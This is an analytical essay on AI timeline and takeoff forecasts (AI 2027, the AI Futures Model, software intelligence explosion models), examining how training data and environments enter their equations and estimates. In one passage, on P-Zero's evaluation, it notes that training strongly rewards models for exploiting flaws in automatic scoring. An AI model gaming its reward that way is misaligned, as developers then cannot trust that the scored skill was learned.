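Lifland revised both methods in May 2025, after feedback. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 for time-horizon extension, and from December 2028 to March 2030 for benchmarks and gaps. Lifland made seven changes, none of which concerned data. The largest, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months to one median and eight to the other. The rest adjusted the chance of accelerating growth, the growth of labor and compute, and the share of progress that comes from software.

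In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug in how their program calculated the rise in AI research speed-up over time. Halfway between a speed-up of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the program used 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87, an error that moved the median by about nine months. Lifland told AXRP that overestimating AI's early help with research was also a major reason the project's later model gives later dates.

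The size of these corrections shows how much the forecast depends on the speed-up. The speed-up applies to all software progress, which implicitly includes building environments.

### From coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and holds computing power fixed. For each later milestone, they estimate how many years human researchers would need to reach it without AI assistance, then divide by the AI research speed-up. The speed-up rises exponentially with the share of the work completed, so a step that would take people *H* years takes

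$$T=H\times\frac{1/m_1-1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

calendar years, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the speed-ups at its beginning and end. With their median inputs, this formula comes close to the published results.

| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up | Formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
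| To superintelligence in all cognitive work | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The first published figure is lower because Kokotajlo and Lifland also allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, they expect something to be missing, and this is where environments enter the calculation:

| What the superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Human-only time |
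|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 0 |
| Skills its environments did not teach, at no extra compute | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Skills its environments did not teach, at much higher compute | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

In the 25% case, the bottleneck is designing, building and testing new environments. AI 2027 estimates that this work would take human engineers one to four years. Users cannot change this estimate separately, because AI 2027 merges all the cases except "nothing" into one distribution with a median of four years.

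They then apply the same speed-up to environment building as to everything else. With a speed-up that rises from five to 25, the two years of human work take about 2.4 months, and the superhuman researcher arrives in May 2027. If people had to build the environments at the ordinary pace, it would arrive in March 2029. The arrival date therefore depends far more on whether AI speeds up the building than on how much building there is. Doubling the work from two human years to four adds only 2.4 months, whereas removing AI's help adds almost 22.

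A factor of five or more may be reasonable for this kind of work, because the coding part of an environment could go faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland assume. They expect superhuman coders to write code about 100 times as fast as people. Their overall speed-up is much lower mainly because researchers must still wait for experiments.

The verifier is harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest tasks such as replicating a paper, predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or having a model whose training data ends six months ago predict which research since then proved most promising. The answer to the last task already exists, but six months of research contains a limited number of breakthroughs. They acknowledge that correct answers for such tasks seem very hard to obtain and that this could be a "huge conceptual blocker." They reason that many coding tasks have the same problem, so whatever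 solved it for the superhuman coder might work again. If not, they treat the gap as a scientific one.

### Why the story's claim need not affect the dates

The timelines forecast ends when the superhuman coder arrives. In the story, coding automation lets OpenBrain produce environments quickly from that same point, which is too late to affect the superhuman coder's arrival date.

It could affect the later dates through the speed-up of five, but Kokotajlo and Lifland derived that number without it. Their list of benefits has four items:

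- concentrating computing power on the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times faster)
- running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2)
- wasting less compute (1.2 to 2)
- running more elaborate experiments (1.1 to 1.5)

AI 2027 then applies a penalty of up to 20%, because copies of one AI share blind spots, and the product is 5.8. It mentions only after this calculation that superhuman coders could also build richer and more varied training environments, as an example of a benefit missing from the list. It gives this benefit no number, notes that there may also be unknown bottlenecks, and settles on five.

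The listed benefits would still multiply to 5.8 if AI turned out to be useless at building environments. If AI turned out to be excellent at it and this raised the initial speed-up from 5 to 7.5, the step from coder to researcher would shorten by only about a month. Because the forecast divides the human-only time by the speed-up, it assumes by default that AI builds environments quickly, but it offers no evidence about environment building itself.

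AI 2027 measures the speed-up against human-only researchers, who may use AI to generate synthetic data but not to improve the training process. The synthetic data from OpenBrain's three datacenters would therefore count mostly as ordinary human progress, while AI-designed environments would presumably count toward the speed-up.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define software as algorithms and data together, so data is absorbed into software rather than treated as a separate input. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a newsletter essay inspired by AI 2027, calls data research the foundation of algorithmic progress. If that is right, a list of benefits that covers only experiments leaves out much of the work the speed-up is supposed to accelerate.

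### The long-form data objection

Soon after publication, critics argued that AI 2027 overlooks a shortage of data for teaching AI to do very long tasks. The argument goes as follows:

1. A superhuman coder has to work reliably on projects that last for months.
2. Such a project involves more material than current models handle well. One estimate for six months of papers, code, logs and feedback is 2.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about a million after summarizing.
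3. Models can search, skip or compress this material, but they need training on long projects to learn when to do so.
4. The training examples have to show the whole course of the work, including failed attempts and feedback, and almost no such records are public.
5. AI cannot generate the records, because it cannot yet do the work.

Companies will therefore have to collect the examples by hand, which could delay a superhuman coder by a few years to several decades.

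The forecasters more or less accept the opening premise, since Lifland himself estimates a six-month horizon on real work. The story also includes collection by hand, with OpenBrain's 20,000 workers producing 40 million hours of recordings a year, enough for 40,000 projects of 1,000 hours each. It is unknown whether that would be enough. But if recording starts in January 2027, the first six-month projects finish in July, four months after the superhuman coder arrives, so OpenBrain would have to start earlier or use shorter projects.

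The fourth premise is more doubtful, because it assumes that training examples must be about as long as the tasks they prepare a model for. Its defenders argue by analogy that a model trained only on three-word phrases could not learn to write paragraphs. Lifland said on AXRP that planning and error correction are general skills that help with tasks of any length. He thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. He admits that he has trouble making this precise, and that he set the relevant parameter partly by intuition.

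Reinforcement learning also weakens the premise. The model produces its own record of the work, including the failures, so developers do not need a recording of someone doing it. They need long tasks whose results can be verified, and these become the scarce input instead. Some commentators on AI 2027 expected software engineering to be easy to automate because semi-automated pipelines can turn public code into environments, and better AI would improve those pipelines.

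Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a related argument, based on Amdahl's law, that if AI cannot speed up the gathering of human data, that step will limit the pace of all research. They reply that synthetic data will probably ease this bottleneck, and that better choices can make up for a slow step. An AI that picks experiments three times as valuable triples progress even if it runs them no faster. This reply works when a better experiment can replace the missing input. It is weaker for environments that teach research taste, because the AI would need research taste to make up for not having them.

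Later evidence favors the forecasters on software. By the time of the AXRP interview, METR's latest 50% horizon was about 14 hours, up from what Lifland recalled as roughly two hours a year earlier. That is still about a seventieth of a six-month project. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on easily checked software tasks is around 20 times longer than on METR's suite, though its author had expected a factor of four. A factor of 20 would extend the 14-hour horizon to 280 hours, or seven working weeks. AI has apparently reached tasks of that length without a large public archive of month-long human projects.

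Verifiers are also easiest to build for these tasks, so the result does not settle the question for research taste, where success is much harder to score. Forethought considers a broader form of the objection, in which AI needs millions of recorded attempts at every job and collecting them takes years or decades. It concludes that data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one. To represent even a moderate slowdown of this kind in AI 2027's forecasts, a user would have to lengthen a doubling time or a human-only estimate by hand.

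## The AI Futures Model: data assumed to keep pace with algorithms

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a successor to these forecasts, the AI Futures Model, which uses one set of equations for both timelines and takeoff. Its main milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff while using 5% of the company's computing power. Unlike AI 2027's superhuman coder, it does not have to work 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The new model still has no variable for data, but its builders state what they assume about data, and Eli Lifland moved his own forecast partly because he doubts that assumption.

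### From coding labor to software efficiency

The model measures AI ability by effective compute, *E*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, *S*. As *E* grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks and becomes more efficient at those it can already do, while people do the rest. The model combines the labor on all these tasks into coding labor, *L*, using the CES formula with *ρ* = −2, so a task that AI cannot do severely limits the total.

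Coders at an AI company mostly build and run experiments, which also take computing power. *Experiment throughput*, *X*, is the amount of experimental work the company completes in a given time. It depends on *L* and on experiment compute, *K*:

$$X=\left[\alpha\,(K^{0.65})^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,(L^{0.5})^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=-0.155$$

Both inputs have diminishing returns. The exponent of 0.5 converts parallel labor into serial labor, so multiplying the number of coders by 100 has the same effect as making each original coder work 10 times as fast. At the median estimate of −0.155 for *ρ*, serial labor and compute are slight complements.

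Research taste, *T*, then multiplies throughput. A company that picks experiments twice as valuable gets twice as much from the same number of them. The product of the two is research effort, which raises software efficiency:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=T\,X\,S^{-\beta}$$

This is the research equation from growth economics with *λ* set to 1, because *X* already includes the diminishing returns. Better software raises effective compute, which improves both the AI coders and the AI's research taste, and these in turn improve the software further.

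The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7. AI replaces whichever researchers it surpasses, and the company's taste is the average of those who remain. At first AI replaces only the weakest researchers, so the average barely moves. Once AI surpasses nearly everyone, the company's taste rises as fast as the AI's own.

The December version uses time horizon separately, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The forecasters extended METR's trend, fitting the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, and then chose the horizon at which an AI could replace the coding staff. That choice is largely a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The forecasters also expect each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last,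 because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth would never reach.

### A hundred times the coding labor

Suppose AI gives a company 100 times its original coding labor but no more experiment compute. Serial labor then rises tenfold. The effect on throughput depends on the weight *α*, which one can work out from the forecasters' estimate of how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor. Their 90% range is 2 to 201 times the normal pace. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 20, which implies an *α* of 0.63.

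| Ceiling with unlimited coding labor | Throughput with 100 times the labor | Throughput with a million times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| 201 | 3.3 | 19 |

With the middle ceiling, 100 times the coding labor slightly more than doubles the pace of research. Ten times the experiment compute would do more, raising throughput 2.5-fold. In the model, a company that has automated its coding would therefore need better judgment about experiments, more computing power, or both.

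### The data assumption

The AI Futures Project assumes that data keeps pace with algorithms, so if AI help triples the pace of algorithmic progress, the supply of useful data also grows three times as fast. The equations include no expense or staff time for this growth. Lifland adds that data could in practice be more or less of a bottleneck than the model assumes.

The announcement names data, alongside compute and labor, among the inputs whose growth may slow soon, but the forecasters project only compute and labor year by year. A user can see what happens if the company's chip purchases level off in 2028, for example, but not what happens if its purchases of training tasks level off.

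The assumption applies to much of the modeled progress, since software contributes most of the progress toward human-level AI in the majority of the model's simulations. It also affects the starting values, because the forecasters set the initial growth of software efficiency from an estimate for 2024. The rate that the model carries forward therefore already includes any gains that year from better data.

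### Environment building as coding, taste or neither

AI's effect on the supply of environments depends on which part of the model includes building them, and that work is varied enough to fit in several parts.

If environment building counts as *coding*, AI takes it over along with the coding staff's other work. An Automated Coder can then build environments by definition, so a company with a shortage of environments that AI cannot fix does not yet have an Automated Coder. Such a shortage would matter a great deal because coding tasks are strongly complementary. Suppose environment building is a tenth of all coding tasks and people still have to do it, while AI does the other nine tenths in unlimited amounts. Even if all the human coders move to building environments, coding labor rises only about 32-fold. With the middle ceiling, throughput then rises 1.8-fold instead of 20-fold.

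Counting environment building as coding could also understate AI's contribution. The throughput formula describes work that has to wait for experiments, and its exponent of 0.5 reflects coders getting in each other's way. Someone writing tasks for one programming library rarely has to wait for a colleague writing them for another. Builders do need compute to test whether a model can solve or cheat a task, but less than a large training experiment needs. If environment building is relatively easy to parallelize and needs relatively little compute, a hundredfold increase in AI labor could raise output by much more than a factor of two. Lifland makes a similar but more general point about takeoff: he expects companies with vast amounts of AI labor to shift toward research that needs more labor and less compute, and the model leaves out this shift.

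If environment building counts as *research taste*, AI takes it over later but the benefit is larger. Deciding which skill a model lacks, and what would count as evidence that it has learned the skill, resembles choosing an experiment. Taste multiplies research effort directly, with no exponent to reduce its effect. If everyone at the company had the taste of its best researcher, progress would be about 3.4 times as fast, a larger gain than 100 times the coding labor would bring. A lack of good verifiers would then appear as slow growth in AI's research taste, which a user could represent by lowering the parameter for that growth.

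Some of the work is neither, since a company may have to recruit specialists, license software to copy, or pay doctors and lawyers to write rubrics. The model covers this work only by assuming that data improves in proportion to algorithms, which can produce a large error. Suppose, for illustration, that half of software progress comes from data and half from algorithms, and that AI makes the algorithmic half five times as fast. Under the model's assumption, data speeds up equally and total progress is five times as fast. If data instead keeps its old pace, total progress is three times as fast when the two halves add up, and no faster when better algorithms are useless without matching data. To represent this kind of shortage, a user has to raise *β*, which makes all software progress harder.

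Most environments probably need all three kinds of work. Treating environment building as coding is a good approximation for software tasks with existing tests, but a poor one for environments that would teach research taste, where writing the verifier is the hard part.

### How fast the doublings follow each other

Research taste also determines whether AI progress keeps accelerating after AI has taken over all the research. To compare the new model with AI 2027, the AI Futures Project defines *b* as the time the AI research speed-up takes to double, divided by the time its previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes ten months and the second takes seven, *b* is 0.7. Values below 1 mean that the doublings get faster.

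The forecasters calculate *b* for a simplified case in which compute stays fixed, coding no longer improves, and only research taste gets better. They call an acceleration under these conditions a *taste-only singularity*. Let *m* be the number of times that research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. To double taste, software efficiency then has to rise by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*m*. Meanwhile, the growth rate of software is proportional to *S* to the power *m* − *β*, since taste raises it and the exhaustion of easy ideas lowers it. Putting the two together gives

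$$b=2^{\,\beta/m-1}$$

The median values are 0.315 for *β* and 0.248 for *m*, so software has to become about 16 times as efficient for taste to double. The formula gives a *b* of about 1.2, which means each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The forecasters are far from sure of this value. In 38% of their simulations *b* is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7, roughly the value in AI 2027.

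| *b* | Time for five doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 7.4 years |

Actual takeoffs in the model are faster than the table suggests, because compute keeps growing and better coding still helps a little.

For environments, the important quantity is *m*. If a shortage of training tasks for choosing and interpreting experiments reduced *m* by 20%, *b* would rise from 1.2 to 1.5. If plentiful tasks increased *m* by 27%, *b* would fall to 1, the threshold for acceleration. The forecasters estimated *m* from how quickly AI systems had moved through the range of human performance on various metrics. Those metrics all provide some way of scoring attempts, which training for research taste has mostly lacked. The historical pace may therefore overestimate how quickly AI systems will improve at research taste, unless someone works out how to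 score it.

### Lifland's doubts and Kokotajlo's expectations

The forecasters publish personal estimates alongside the model's output. With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date for an Automated Coder is late 2030. He adjusts this to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and data bottlenecks that it leaves out.

The announcement does not divide the year and a half between them. Lifland thinks modeling data would lengthen timelines "a bit," mainly in cases where synthetic data is hard to rely on fully. His reason for the other part is more concrete. The main timelines calculation for AI 2027 gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 on instinct and came to think the later date was more accurate. Judging from his wording, data probably accounts for well under half of the change. He also raised his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085,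 so part of his uncertainty is about very long delays, which hardly affect a median.

Lifland adjusts takeoff in the opposite direction, raising from 43% to 60% the chance that superintelligence follows an Automated Coder within three years. His main reason is that the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He does not give data as a main reason for a slower takeoff.

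Kokotajlo relies more than Lifland on the supply of environments, though he worries about it less. He thinks it quite plausible that greatly scaled-up versions of current systems could automate all or almost all AI research. These systems would train on environments that are orders of magnitude more diverse, many of them with tasks that are also orders of magnitude longer. He says current AI is weak at learning from few examples and at learning continuously on the job, and suggests that being able to build new environments quickly and train on them might make up for the lack of continual learning.

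The two positions are compatible. Kokotajlo describes what would follow if companies had the environments, and Lifland doubts that the supply will keep up. But Kokotajlo does not estimate what orders of magnitude more environments would cost or who would build them. The cost could be high. Kokotajlo worried that METR would nearly give up measuring time horizons by 2027, because the cost of building and timing test tasks grows exponentially with their length.

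He did expect progress to slow for a different reason. Time horizons had grown faster since 2024, and he thought it very plausible that this was because companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning. They could not keep scaling it at that pace once it took up most of their training compute. With his other parameters fixed, his version of the model has an Automated Coder arriving in 2034 under steady exponential growth in horizons, but in 2030 under the doubling time of about four months from the reinforcement learning era. The faster trend relies on the same assumption about continued environment building as AI 2027's 4.5-month doubling time.

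### Five years later than AI 2027

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. AI 2027's time-horizon method, run the same way with accelerating horizons, gives January 2027. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI help before full coding automation | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
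| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input | 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. First, AI 2027's model did not properly include diminishing returns to software research. If AI doubled the pace of research and the help stayed at that level, the old model doubled software growth permanently, while in the new model growth is faster at first and then slows as the easy improvements run out. Second, the new model assigns much lower speed-ups to AI systems that fall short of a superhuman coder. About half of that reduction comes from correcting the programming bug in AI 2027's timelines forecast, and the rest from replacing its more optimistic way of filling in the intermediate values.

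Of these forecasts, the last item comes closest to testing what happens when modelers add a variable for a missing input. AI 2027's timelines model assumed that software progress depended only on labor. When the forecasters added experiments as a required input, AI labor could no longer speed up research by itself, and the forecast date moved about a year later.

The model takes the growth of a company's compute as given, and AI researchers in it cannot produce more chips, but they might well produce more environments. An explicit environment variable could therefore cause a longer delay than experiment compute did if people had to build the environments, or hardly any delay if AI built them, so it would be a mistake to assume that data would add another year.

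### The updates of 2026

In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the model's website would use Kokotajlo's parameters by default instead of Lifland's. The default forecast date is therefore Kokotajlo's, which is earlier than Lifland's. It also leaves out Lifland's allowance for data, which he adds to the model's output by hand.

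In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

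The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed how the model estimates the compute requirement for an Automated Coder. The model previously based this estimate on time horizons alone. It now also uses the revenue of the leading AI company and the *coding speed-up*, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies code with AI than without it.

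The forecasters prefer the method based on the coding speed-up. In a simple version of it, Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 and the speed-up for an Automated Coder at 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. According to the AI Futures Project, the time-horizon, revenue and coding methods all gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident.

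None of these methods measures the supply of data. A shortage would affect revenue or the coding speed-up only once it had begun to slow companies down. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, raises the same difficulty about alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He notes that past alignment problems have already held down the coding speed-up, so the trend includes them. But if alignment is a complement to technical ability and improves more slowly, the trend could slow once alignment becomes the scarce input. The same argument also applies to training environments.

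The August version also simulates the leading company's training run, because software improvements take effect only after a model has trained with them. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It is realistic for environments too, since a finished environment adds no ability until a model has practiced in it. The forecasters wrote that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught." They did not add a separate variable for data, which would be one way to address that problem.

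Lifland also raised two parameters for research taste after seeing early results of an evaluation by P-Zero Research. Together the changes increase *m* by about 16%, which would lower *b* from 1.2 to about 1.07 if the other December values stayed the same. According to the AI Futures Project, the biggest reason he and Kokotajlo disagree about takeoff is how fast AI's research taste improves. In August, Kokotajlo's median for this rate was 3 and Lifland's was 2.3.

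Halstead reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on P-Zero's verifiable tasks. This evaluation is also relevant to the supply of environments, because it shows that people can write automatically scored tasks for at least part of this skill. It is less clear whether such tasks also work for training, which strongly rewards models for exploiting flaws in the scoring.

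Lifland repeated his December statement about data word for word. The model still assumed that data progress was proportional to algorithmic progress, and data bottlenecks were still one of the main reasons he expected the Automated Coder later than the model's forecast.

### A faster November than the model allowed

The forecasts changed far more in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculate that AI help alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

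The throughput formula shows why it was so unexpected. With the middle ceiling of 20, the twofold coding speed-up that Kokotajlo estimated in August would make research only about 13% faster. To make research 1.7 times as fast through coding alone, a company would need about 22 times its original coding labor, which is roughly what Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder to provide.

Better research taste could make up the difference. To revise their forecast, Lifland and his coauthors kept the existing equations and parameter ranges and selected the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In the median one, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The median date for a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, an AI that makes all human researchers at a company obsolete, is February 2027 in these simulations. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the date later,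 because it selects runs in which the speed-up grew more slowly than usual. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, whereas in August Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2028.

The selection attributes the extra speed to coding, taste and the other existing parameters because the model contains no other explanations. If AI had instead sped up progress by greatly increasing the supply of good environments, the same simulations would match, and the model would attribute the speedup to the wrong cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that part of the recent acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. In the software equation, that would mean more progress from the same research effort, a change unrelated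 to how much AI labor a company has.

METR's findings count against a severe shortage. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. It is hard to see how Anthropic's progress could have doubled in speed if the company had been running out of useful training tasks in 2026. But this evidence covers only one company at its present pace. In the simulations behind the February 2027 date, AI research goes even faster, and every simulation assumes that the supply of data keeps pace.

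## Software intelligence explosion models that count data as software

The AI Futures Model leaves data out of its equations and assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Models of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI accelerates its own improvement without more computing power, tend to define data as part of software. In these models, any gain from better training environments is a software gain, and AI that speeds up software progress also speeds up environment building. Tom Davidson, whose Full Takeoff Model preceded GATE, published one such model with Houlden in 2025.

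### Fixed compute and growing AI labor

The simulation starts once AI has taken over AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. They hold computing power constant and simulate only the software half. "Software" here covers algorithms, data, fine-tuning, the programs that let a model use tools, and techniques that let it think for longer.

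Software progress has two inputs, experiment compute and the labor of designing better AI. Experiment compute stays fixed. Labor is proportional to the level of software, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers if software becomes twice as efficient.

Progress then accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β* in the research equation. Forecasters usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β* is the returns to research effort. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 1.5 doublings of software efficiency, or a 2.8-fold gain. The same chips can then run 2.8 times as many automated researchers, who make the next improvement sooner.

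*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

Those estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also show that they are fragile. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they make a rough calculation for an AI lab in which experiment compute grew at a logarithmic rate of 1.3, labor at 0.85 and software at 1.1 (a tripling). With a weight of two thirds on compute, the combined input grew at 1.15, which puts *r* slightly below 1. During a software intelligence explosion, only labor can grow, and it has a weight of one third, so the effective value of *r* drops to about 0.3.

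Whether AI could start an explosion is therefore uncertain even without considering data. A reader raised a further doubt with the modelers: much of the recent progress came from using up a stock of existing text, mainly the internet, and more AI researchers cannot find another stock like it. One of the modelers agreed that careless treatment of data was among the biggest weaknesses of the model, and of most thinking on the subject. AI would have to find untapped sources, write demonstrations and build virtual environments, as human researchers do now. The modeler added that internet text teaches many real tasks poorly, so abundant AI labor might produce better-targeted data.

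Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, also count synthetic data and training environments as software, but they list limits on data among the frictions that could slow software progress. Both descriptions are reasonable because research produces data and also uses it. However, the equation includes data only as a product of research.

### Data's share of measured progress

The definition of software matters because Epoch AI suspects that data contributed a great deal to past software progress. Epoch's best guess is that software became ten times as efficient each year, which implies a gain of about a million times over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that gain.

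Epoch credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that data is the explanation. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay for data, and one supplier, Surge AI, takes in more than $1 billion a year. *Distillation*, in which a smaller model trains on a larger one's output, shows how large the gains can be. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, though part of that saving appears only because analysts usually leave out the compute that trained the larger model.

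The rival explanation for gains in algorithmic efficiency is larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 72% of measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and amount of data. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the apparent progress from new discoveries could therefore come from companies running a few old ideas on more chips. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion concerns runs 100,000 times larger. Gundlach's team also took its figure for data from earlier studies.

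In 2026, researchers compared data and algorithms directly. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different pairings of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

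The two gains overlap. Upgrading data and recipes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the period, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12 from data and 3.7 from recipes would give 44. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for slightly more than half of the combined gain if the whole overlap is credited to recipes, and about nine tenths if it is credited to data.

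These figures may not carry over to the largest models. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they benefit more from careful filtering. Much research on recipes has helped keep enormous training runs stable, a benefit that small runs cannot show. The experiments also covered only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from text, so they did not measure reinforcement learning environments. The evidence on those is indirect. Epoch notes that AI improved over the year before its post without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

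The 2025 model could still be right even if data accounts for a large share of software progress. If AI can improve data as readily as it improves algorithms, separating the two does not change *r*. This is plausible for text because testing a filter means training small models on the text it keeps, and automated researchers could do much of that.

At the other extreme, if AI cannot improve data at all, only the algorithmic part of past progress feeds back into more AI labor, and *r* shrinks in proportion. An *r* of 1.2 falls below 1 if data accounts for more than 17% of past progress, and an *r* of 1.9 does if data accounts for more than 47%. If data's share is half or more, as in the 2026 experiments, neither value would sustain acceleration. The forecast therefore depends on the assumption that AI can improve data, which comes entirely from defining software to include data.

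The estimates of *r* could also be too high because of how they count data. They compare growth in software with growth in research effort. If the software figure includes gains from data but the effort figure leaves out the contractors who made the data, research looks more productive than it was, provided that spending on data has grown faster than research staff. According to Transformer's July 2026 news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies' spending on outside data rose to billions of dollars a year within two years.

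Data's importance helps the case for an explosion in one respect. If most gains came from running old algorithms at a larger scale, AI with a fixed supply of chips could not repeat them, but gains from data might not depend on scale. Epoch raises the possibility of an explosion driven "just by building better RL environments," though it does not know how far that could go.

A single software variable also combines efficiency and capability, which environments affect to different degrees. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of the same AI, while a new environment mostly teaches AI to do something it could not do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately and finds that progress through efficiency alone eventually stalls on tasks AI cannot do. When the model was fitted to recent data, however, efficiency had lower returns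 than capability in 80% of simulated draws. If environments mainly raise capability, a mild shortage might do less damage than the one-variable model implies.

### Forethought's case that the explosion would survive

Forethought concludes that data will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. It divides the future into three phases. First, companies scale up current methods until AI matches human AI researchers. Then the explosion takes place inside a data center, and afterwards AI learns the other jobs in the economy. Forethought spends most of its argument on the second phase, where it considers the quantity, quality and coverage of data separately.

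Forethought worries least about the quantity of data. Software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, so extrapolating it does not require a growing supply of data. Researchers can also run many experiments on the same data. And with compute fixed, no company could train on more and more data anyway. Some algorithms work better in larger training runs, and Forethought accepts that this could halve *r* and block an explosion, but it regards this as a shortage of compute rather than data.

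The point about reuse is stronger for text than for environments, because a company needs harder tasks as its models improve. The need for harder tasks falls under quality in Forethought's scheme, and Forethought does expect some trouble with quality.

The trouble comes from what it calls the *human-quality ceiling*. Developers have so far raised data quality by extracting what people already know or have made. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations. Companies such as Mechanize make environments in which AI has to rebuild existing software. There is nothing to extract above the level of the best people, so AI would have to use scarce compute to reason out better demonstrations, or invent tasks that teach it to write better software than any that exists.

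Forethought thinks AI could build training environments, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already build environments for tasks they could not do themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which lists running out of suitable data as the first bottleneck to progress, warns that models trained repeatedly on their own output have stopped improving and sometimes got worse. But that evidence concerns naive repetition, whereas environments add a verifier, which gives the model new information as long as the verifier is right.

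Forethought expects a one-time slowdown in progress when data quality passes the ceiling. It also notes that data in many areas is already close to that ceiling. If software progress has not slowed in those areas, the effect is probably small.

Forethought describes a *paradigm tax*: AI that had matched human researchers could fall behind them in working with its own inventions, because its training data and environments would have been built around older methods. Current language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. They can work with the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. When AI invents something as important as the Transformer, no such material will exist, and training environments built around the old way of doing research will become less useful.

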